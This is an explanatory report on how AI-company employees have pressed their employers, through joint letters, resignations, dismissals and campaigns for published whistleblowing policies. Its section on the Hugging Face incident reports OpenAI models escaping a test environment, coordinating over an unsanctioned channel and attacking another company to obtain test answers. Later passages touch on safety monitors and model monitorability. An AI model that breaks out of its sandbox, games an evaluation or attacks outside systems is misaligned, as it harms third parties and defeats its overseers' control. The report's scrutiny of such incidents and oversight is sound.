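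Mowshowitz is probably right about a letter meant to show the government how widely staff share a concern. Vague wording would do more harm in a letter to a company about its safety plan, because the company could satisfy a vague request with a vague document. Employees might do better with 200 signatures under a precise request than with 1,200 under one that any manager could endorse. The comments page partly solves this problem, since people can sign a moderate joint text and state their own stronger views beside it.

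### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan reports that the models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Any change at OpenAI that summer could have come from the incident, the letter or both.

According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages on an improvised board on 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Roughly 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned channel, and about 700 of them took part in an attack, stealing credentials and copying private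 code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police.

The incident probably helped the letter too, because employees deciding whether to sign in the last week of July had just read about a loss of control at one of the leading companies. The organisers had probably started work before the incident, since it's unlikely that they drafted a text, settled the wording with several companies and gathered more than 1,100 signatures within seven days.

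### Company endorsements and training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* almost at once, but their endorsements are weak evidence of pressure from staff because both companies already held the position. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman told reporters that he had discussed pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language.

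Critics suspected the companies of ulterior motives. Robert O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed the letter, replied that the concern was sincere and that critics might doubt it partly out of fear, because it would be disturbing if people really thought things were this serious. He may well be right about the signers, but their sincerity doesn't show that the letter influenced their employers.

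OpenAI also paused some training. Two days after the letter, Axios reported that Altman had said the Hugging Face breach forced the pause. The day before that report, Mowshowitz mentioned a podcast in which Altman had described at least a partial halt. In August the company took further steps to slow training because its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. According to Not For Private Gain, it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Astra launched on 3 September (Blumenthal, 2026).

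The evidence that the letter caused these pauses is weak on nearly every step of the procedure. OpenAI gave other reasons for pausing, the first pause had probably begun before the letter came out, and the signers had not asked for a pause. A company whose models have just attacked another firm would be about as likely to pause without a staff letter as with one, so the pauses are almost no evidence that the letter worked.

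### Altman's promise to outside evaluators

On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. This would be a substantial change, because outsiders with such access could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. But *Pacing the Frontier* contains no request for this access, and other events explain the promise better.

After the breach, OpenAI gave data to two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Three days before Altman's promise, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to ask him why the auditors had, according to press reports, received data on only one week of the operation. Anthropic had also just pledged to embed evaluators with employee-level access, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's promise as a response to that pledge. Competition, Blumenthal's questions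 and the embarrassment of the breach are enough to explain the promise.

The promise then shrank. Within a week, outside experts backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had published conditions for embedded evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). On 22 September OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access, according to Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

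The terms are better than nothing. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

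This is still much less access than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

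In November OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the September White House accord. Mowshowitz points out that the company did not mention Altman's promise. Crediting the government is convenient for OpenAI, which has delivered less than Altman, its chief executive, offered. The company's account contains no evidence that the staff letter influenced the programme.

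### The government's answer

The letter's addressee was slow to respond and then did not do what it asked. In mid-September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and said that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said on television that companies afraid of their own technology could simply stop, according to *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Later that month, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this stance even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

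The voluntary accord followed on 29 September. Six American companies signed it, including xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Trump said the companies were "going to be policing each other", as quoted by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. In December the six agreed that by the end of the month each would hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

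Those roadmaps could become the closest that several companies have come to publishing safety plans at the same time. The signers had asked instead for an international effort to build tools for pacing development. The letter may have made the accord a little more likely, but the breach and the chief executives' own calls for a slowdown explain it at least as well.

### How the letters grade

| Letter | Addressee | Main request | Grade |
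|---|---|---|---|
| *Right to Warn* (June 2024) | AI companies | Four protections for staff who raise risks | Possible effect on anonymous channels; no visible effect on exit terms at OpenAI or on public disclosure |
| *Not For Private Gain* (2025) | Two attorneys general | Keep OpenAI under nonprofit control | Possible effect, including a required yearly report |
| Amazon staff letter (late 2025) | Amazon | A public plan, about energy | Untried for safety plans |
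| *We Will Not Be Divided* (February 2026) | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Keep refusing two military uses | Untried as pressure to publish |
| Google staff letter (April 2026) | Google's chief executive | Refuse classified military work | Untried as pressure to publish |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | US government | Support for tools to pace AI development | No visible effect on the request; untried as pressure on companies to publish |

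Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* already want more from their employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like AI companies to start designing the pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for more transparency about frontier training, internal use of models and the safeguards around them. If they and like-minded colleagues sent these requests to named companies in a letter with a deadline, it would be the first real test of whether a staff letter can get a company to publish a superintelligence plan.

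## Resigning or speaking out as an individual

An employee can also act alone, which is faster than organising a letter and requires no agreement on wording, but one person then faces all the consequences. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped the agreements that had kept its former staff silent, less than two weeks after one of them disclosed that he had refused to sign. No individual has got a developer to publish a superintelligence plan, although in September 2026 a team lead at Anthropic confirmed that his company didn't have one.

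### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract term that forbids current or former employees from criticising the company. OpenAI's lasted for life, and Kelsey Piper of Vox, in a report that Willison quotes, found that former employees broke it even by admitting that it existed. Current staff therefore had little chance of learning from former colleagues what they would face when they left.

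OpenAI enforced the agreement through vested equity, the stake in the company that an employee has already earned. It worked in three steps:

1. To keep any vested units, a departing employee had to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) within 60 days, according to a separation letter that Vox obtained and the blogger Hasnain quotes.
2. The exit papers that OpenAI sent contained the lifelong ban on criticism and the ban on mentioning it.
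3. An employee who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all the vested units.

Some people had much less than 60 days. Vox found exit papers that expired after seven. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". The terms may not have been valid, but employees could find out only by risking their equity.

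Daniel Kokotajlo took that risk. He had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, focusing on forecasting. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, dates his resignation announcement on the online forum LessWrong to April 2024 and his follow-up to 11 May. In the follow-up, he said that he had refused to sign and that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. On those figures, losing it would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000.

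Even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, so he could criticise OpenAI but not reveal its secrets. He wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company and wasn't yet sure what he would say.

### What OpenAI withdrew, and why

Piper's report appeared on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman apologised on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, including April 2023 papers with Altman's signature that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity.

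Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused him in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor.

In a memo later in May, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units, whether or not a person had signed, which meant that Kokotajlo would keep his. It released former employees from the ban on criticism, except where the ban was mutual, and said it would remove the ban from its standard exit papers. OpenAI later told senators that it had voided these terms for all current and former employees in May and had sent a follow-up in July, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2024).

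The main rival explanation is that OpenAI was already fixing the problem. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. That may be true, and it could explain why OpenAI changed the papers for future leavers. But a company quietly correcting its forms has little reason to write to people who left years ago, or to call one of them within three hours of a news story. It's also possible that the team noticed the provision because Kokotajlo, who was leaving at about that time, refused to sign.

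This evidence is strong enough to grade the effect on OpenAI's rules as documented. Kokotajlo shares the credit with Piper and the former employees who gave her documents. Piper has not confirmed any account of what started her reporting, so it is unknown how much she relied on his forum comments.

It is harder to tell how many people OpenAI released. More than 500 may have signed, but AIWI found only five who had publicly confirmed their release. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, borrowed an idea from internet companies that state on their websites that they have never received a secret order for user data, and delete the statement if one arrives. Former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI could say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more informative. But many people never comment on an old employer, so a count of five doesn't show that the rest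 are still bound.

In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had also been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. The removals began two weeks after Piper's report, so the scandal at OpenAI is a likely cause, but Anthropic might have reviewed its contracts anyway.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

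Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In early September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

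Of his two employers, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, notes that most earlier resignations of this kind had been aimed at OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but Stanciuc quotes him as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also thought the company was not clearly on course to find one.

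This is about the best evidence an outsider could get on whether Anthropic has a private plan it declines to publish, because Hubinger's job is to know, he still worked there, and the admission was awkward for his employer. Stanciuc calls it "unprompted", but Hubinger was answering Coxon, so the resignation did bring out new information, from a colleague rather than the company.

An employee's post is still very different from a company publication. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, said in a similar thread that he was posting in a personal capacity. Neither man can commit the company to anything. Their posts have no thresholds, no review date and no earlier version to compare them with, and a regulator cannot fine Anthropic for departing from them. Hubinger also described a gap, whereas in a published plan Anthropic would have to explain how it meant to fill that gap or what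 it would do if it failed. Nolan mentions a document that does carry legal weight, the prospectus in which a company must disclose its risks before selling shares to the public. But a company can warn investors about a danger in a prospectus without explaining how it will deal with that danger.

Coxon's posts had 100 million views within days, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits him with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. That is probably too generous, because the report came out less than a week after his post and the Hugging Face breach had alarmed Congress since July, though he may have affected the timing. The speaker of New York's city council, Julie Menin, asked him to testify on 5 October as the council weighed a package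 of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

None of this produced a plan from Anthropic, though Coxon hadn't asked for one. He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". In October, the month after Hubinger's post, Anthropic retired the only alignment goal in its public roadmap.

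### Robinson's essay

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company soon afterwards and explained his reasons in *The Atlantic*. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his argument that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He wrote that failures are inevitable with that approach and become more dangerous as the technology becomes more capable. His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its models from going rogue during testing. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices.

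The comparison with nuclear safeguards is demanding. A nuclear plant's operator normally has to satisfy a regulator that the plant is safe before switching it on. A developer held to that standard would need something close to a superintelligence plan before training the system. But Robinson called for stronger safeguards, and a company can't meet that demand by releasing a particular document on a particular date.

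### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside auditor. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

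A week later the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and say they believe they stayed within the mandates of their jobs. Each gave a separate account:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he says, and the company was still writing its rules for such an investigation while he worked on it.
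- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to spot trouble. He says senior people supported this and that he took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them.

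They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors and not use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping METR. They also recommended that it keep its most capable models monitorable, and that it publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, with clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement, quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but it did not describe the violations.

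Later that month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. The company was already worried about leaks after one of its engineers was arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers maintain that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

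Disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking designs, because many security-minded people who leak nothing also use them. Both sides could also be partly right, if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI had not made clear or had not enforced against others. OpenAI has the records needed to find out, by comparing the written policy in force in September with what each researcher sent.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked for much of this on 29 October. They wanted to know by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight exists. Citing *The New York Times*, they added that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not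 monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives had replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of it, which suggests the two employees were right.

OpenAI kept METR, naming it on 16 November as one of four outside assessors. This was the first thing the three had asked for. But Altman had promised outside access before the dismissals, so the naming counts only as a possible effect of their letter. Their third request included clear rules on working with outsiders. OpenAI set clear limits on Apollo Research's contact with staff, but the three had hoped for more openness.

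Such disputes have happened before. The Information reported that in 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, over alleged leaks, though it was unclear what they had leaked. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises Aschenbrenner's account, which is that he had written an unwelcome memo and had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had fired a safety executive who had opposed its plans for AI erotica. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". Outsiders could not establish which side was right in any of these cases, but colleagues watching them may become more cautious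 either way.

### Staying, leaving or going to a journalist

AIWI has published case studies of six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous disclosures at AI and large technology companies. These and the cases above allow a rough comparison.

| Choice | Cost | Credibility | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and speak by name | The employer can dismiss the speaker, and may give another reason | Highest, because the knowledge is current and the speaker has reason to protect the employer | Hubinger confirmed that Anthropic had no superintelligence plan |
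| Leave and speak by name | Salary and career, and at OpenAI until 2024 perhaps vested equity | High at first, but knowledge goes out of date and confidentiality terms still apply | OpenAI withdrew its exit terms; Coxon drew politicians' attention |
| Tell a journalist anonymously | Low unless the employer traces the source | Depends on documents and on the reporter's checks | Public scrutiny, and sometimes official inquiries |

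In all six named cases, the person tried internal channels before going outside the company, and the company changed something. These cases probably overstate how often speaking out works, because AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70, and people whose warnings achieved nothing are less likely to become case studies. The changes were also uneven. Jack Poulson spent about a month seeking answers inside Google about a censored search engine for China, then resigned, and Google later abandoned the project. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft updated some safety features but kept the product on sale.

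The personal consequences varied just as much. Three of the six founded organisations, and one still works for the company they criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI says he remains unemployed.

Anonymous disclosure has become much more common. AIWI dates all 16 anonymous cases to the year from March 2025, and six of them concern OpenAI. In one, insiders revealed that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. A company can ignore an unnamed source's opinion about superintelligence far more easily than an internal document. After the press published a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with minors, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the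 Senate opened an investigation.

Anonymity can also fail. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, then used it to compare leaked news stories with those records and work out who had seen the information. A source who isn't identified may still bring suspicion on colleagues. After The Information wrote in September 2026 about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, rumours inside the company blamed Korbak, Wang and Balesni for the leak. They deny it and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit models that nobody can monitor.

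A person can move from an internal complaint to an anonymous disclosure to a public resignation, but can't easily go back. AIWI therefore advises getting legal help before raising a concern, even internally. The October dismissals suggest that staff who deal with outside safety groups should also get written confirmation of what they may share, with whom and through which app.

Speaking out by name may also work better when a former employee and a current one both do it. A company can dismiss a former employee as out of touch or resentful, and a current employee rarely has an occasion to volunteer bad news. Coxon, who had left, gave Hubinger an occasion to speak as a current employee, and what Hubinger said made Coxon much harder to dismiss.

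### Company rules and safety plans

| Case | Effect on company rules | Effect on safety plans |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and other former OpenAI staff (2024) | Documented effect at OpenAI; possible effect at Anthropic | Untried |
| Coxon and Hubinger (September 2026) | Untried | Untried, though Hubinger revealed that there was no plan |
| Robinson (October 2026) | Untried | Untried |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni (October 2026) | Possible effect on outside audits | Untried |

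The columns differ partly because people asked for different things and partly because some requests are easier for a company to meet. OpenAI could delete a clause and write to its former staff within a week, and keeping the clause had become more embarrassing than dropping it. Anthropic could not have published a superintelligence plan that quickly in September because, by Hubinger's account, it had none. An employee who wants a quick result might instead ask the company's leaders to officially confirm or deny what Hubinger wrote in a personal capacity.

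## Getting companies to publish their whistleblowing policies

Most AI developers keep their whistleblowing policies private, so outsiders can't tell how a company would treat an employee who reports a danger. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began asking six developers to publish theirs. No other campaign has asked developers so clearly for one specific document. OpenAI had already published its policy, and Anthropic has since published part of its own. As of December 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral appear not to have published theirs.

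### The Publish Your Policies campaign

More than 35 signatories joined the campaign, including whistleblowing organisations, legal scholars and former employees of AI companies. The call itself, AIWI's *AI Companies*, sorts companies into three levels of openness:

- Level 0: the company discloses that it has a policy, promises not to retaliate and gives a contact address. All six companies had done this much, which AIWI considers too little for outsiders to assess anything.
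- Level 1: the company publishes the policy itself. It should cover who has protection, how investigations and appeals work, and whether staff can enforce their rights.
- Level 2: the company also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how satisfied the reporters were.

AIWI asks every company to reach at least Level 1. The levels measure only openness, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures showing that most of its whistleblowers were unhappy.

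A whistleblowing policy describes procedures and contains no trade secrets, so the usual excuse for secrecy is weak. Companies such as ASML, Heineken and ABN Amro publish theirs, and AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

AIWI's interviews with insiders suggest why posting a policy on the company's internal network isn't enough. Many didn't know or understand their employer's system, and one felt uncomfortable asking about it. Another said that managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training. Anyone can read a public policy without revealing an interest in it.

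AIWI also worked in private. It assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts, including Wim Vandekerckhove, the convenor for ISO 37002, the international standard on whistleblowing systems. It sent the findings to OpenAI's leaders before publishing them. AIWI also supported the Future of Life Institute's research on whistleblowing policies for the AI Safety Index, so companies faced similar demands from both organizations.

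One company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The letter suggests that the company objected to the campaign, but it doesn't show whether the company ever considered publishing its policy.

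### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | OpenAI opens an anonymous reporting line |
| May 2024 | The row over OpenAI's exit agreements begins |
| October 2024 | OpenAI publishes a 3-page policy |
| July 2025 | AIWI launches its campaign |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a partial policy |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
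| 12 January 2026 | OpenAI publishes a 13-page version |
| February 2026 | Anthropic revises its policy, adding channels and a way to ask informally about possible breaches |

OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy nine months before the campaign, so the campaign can't have caused that publication. AIWI itself attributes it to the scandal over the exit agreements.

### Whether Anthropic acted without regulatory pressure

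AIWI wrote in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that Anthropic was the first company to publish its policy "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure". The Future of Life Institute knew of no recent public whistleblowing dispute at Anthropic, so AIWI was fair to rule out scandal, but it overstated the lack of regulatory pressure.

SB 53, which requires large developers to give staff an anonymous reporting channel, was two weeks from taking effect when AIWI wrote. Anthropic published its compliance framework for the law that same month. It had also signed the EU's code of practice. The Future of Life Institute points out that the code lists publishing a whistleblower policy on the company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture. Both the law and the code gave Anthropic a reason to have a policy ready, though neither required the company to publish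 it.

The policy's content is evidence against SB 53 being the main reason Anthropic published it. The policy covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework. Anthropic handles violations of law under a separate policy, which it has not published. If Anthropic had been responding mainly to SB 53, it would more likely have published its rules for reporting violations of that law.

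Google and Meta had the same legal deadline and kept their policies private, so the law was not enough to make a company publish. The campaign was not enough either, since five companies without a public policy received AIWI's request and only Anthropic met even part of it. Anthropic's own attitude to openness probably mattered more than either pressure, though one of them may have affected the timing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic had told the institute by November 2025 that it expected to share more soon. By then the campaign had started and the law had been signed, so the date doesn't show which of them, if either, affected the timing.

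AIWI has reasons to call the decision voluntary. Praise may encourage other companies to follow, and AIWI's campaign looks more important if the law played no part. An account from someone at Anthropic who took part in the decision would be much better evidence.

### Whether the campaign changed OpenAI's policy

On 27 January 2026, AIWI published a preliminary assessment of OpenAI's longer policy. It found that OpenAI had wholly or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 AIWI considered critical. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the three critical improvements were a central role for the compliance team, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and deadlines for replying to people who report concerns.

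That is a close match, but OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way when the findings arrived. SB 53 may have prompted the revision, since it had taken effect eleven days before publication and the new policy links to the law and to the California attorney general's hotline. Competition is another possible cause. The Information's headline described the change as OpenAI one-upping Anthropic, which had published its policy only a month earlier. OpenAI (2026) did not mention the campaign in its announcement.

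The law doesn't explain the whole text, because AIWI found no commitment to several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates to people who file reports and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things without writing them into the policy. The changes that match AIWI's advice are also standard good practice, though, so a compliance lawyer could have suggested them. OpenAI could show whether the campaign changed the text by comparing its draft from before AIWI's findings with the published version. Without that comparison, an effect is possible but undocumented.

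The new deadlines are also narrower than AIWI's summary suggests. OpenAI (2026) aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but both deadlines are in the policy's section on misconduct. The policy gives no deadline for "AI Safety Concerns". The compliance team reviews these with experts and tells the reporter when it has finished. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation". Its purpose is to establish whether the right people made the decision with enough information, not whether the decision was safe.

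An employee who reports expenses fraud therefore gets a firmer process than one who reports a dangerous model. Employees can partly get around this at OpenAI, which lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern but also counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Someone with evidence that a colleague knowingly broke the framework could explicitly report it as misconduct and ask for the deadlines that apply.

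The main text of the longer 2026 policy also omits the first version's useful ban on staff trying to find out who had made an anonymous report (OpenAI, 2024). It instead assures staff that the company can't access the metadata that would identify them. This helps against technical tracing, but not against a manager who guesses the author from the details of the report.

### How to judge a whistleblowing policy

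Six questions cover most of what matters about these whistleblowing policies. The answers below come from descriptions of the policies by OpenAI, Anthropic, AIWI and the Future of Life Institute.

| Question | A strong answer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Former staff, contractors and suppliers as well as employees | Staff and contractors; names former staff only in its EU appendix | Current and former staff, contractors and suppliers |
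| Can people report anonymously? | Yes, and investigators can reply without learning who they are | Yes, with replies | Yes, with replies, through an outside provider |
| Who handles the report? | Someone independent of management and the legal department, who answers to the board | The compliance team, often with HR and sometimes security or legal staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer |
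| What are the deadlines? | Acknowledgement within 7 days and feedback within 3 months | 2 business days and 30 days for misconduct; none for safety concerns | None found |
| Can the reporter appeal? | Yes, to a board committee or an independent body | No procedure given | No procedure given |
| Does the company publish outcomes? | Yes, every year | No | No, though it promises to monitor compliance with the policy |

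Independence is the hardest quality to judge from outside. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers must act in the interest of the company, not the whistleblower. OpenAI has moved coordination to its compliance team, but AIWI found no details showing how independent that team is. The investigator also seeks agreement with the appropriate manager on the outcome of misconduct cases. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports that the company has broken its safety framework and is also the executive responsible for carrying it out.

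Appeals matter most when a company and an employee disagree about whether something is dangerous, because the first reviewer may side with management. OpenAI warns that it may not resolve every safety concern to the employee's complete satisfaction, but it doesn't explain what a dissatisfied employee can do next inside the company.

A reader should also check which outsiders a policy lets staff talk to. OpenAI protects good-faith reports to regulators, law enforcement and legislators. It lists unauthorised disclosure to other third parties as misconduct, and its general policy makes no exception for outside safety researchers, so a researcher who works with outside safety groups could not safely rely on it. This gap matters more since OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) called those dismissals proof of the danger of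 self-policing.

Even a strong policy may be unenforceable in court. AIWI warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly say so and the employment contract doesn't cancel them. It also cites research finding that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. A high share is expected because most whistleblowers try internal channels first, but the figure still supports AIWI's advice to see a lawyer before reporting.

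None of the six companies publishes the outcomes of staff reports, which would show whether companies keep their promises. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would begin regularly publishing reports of unexpected or unauthorised model behaviour, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). It could also publish yearly totals of staff reports and their outcomes without identifying anyone.

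### How Google scores well without a public policy

The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, groups the items into five categories, and averages the categories. The earlier scores come from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 | Policy public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Partly |
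| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | No |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | No |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.5 | No |

Google does well because the Future of Life Institute also gives credit for what companies report in its survey. In the 2025 survey, Google said that its investigators could act without management approval and that its policy prohibited all seven forms of retaliation listed. It gave its public code of conduct as its policy and mentioned several internal policies. Nobody outside Google can compare these answers with the internal texts. In 2026, Google replied that nothing had changed and skipped the questions.

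The institute did not accept every answer. Google chose the option with the fullest set of deadlines, but it scored 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for giving feedback within three months. Still, keeping a policy secret lowers a company's score very little under this method. Only one item measures how easily people can find the policy, and it concerns the people the policy covers rather than the public. Google got 2 out of 10 on that item, and full marks would have raised its overall score by 0.2. The index deals with public access in a separate indicator, which is best read alongside these scores.

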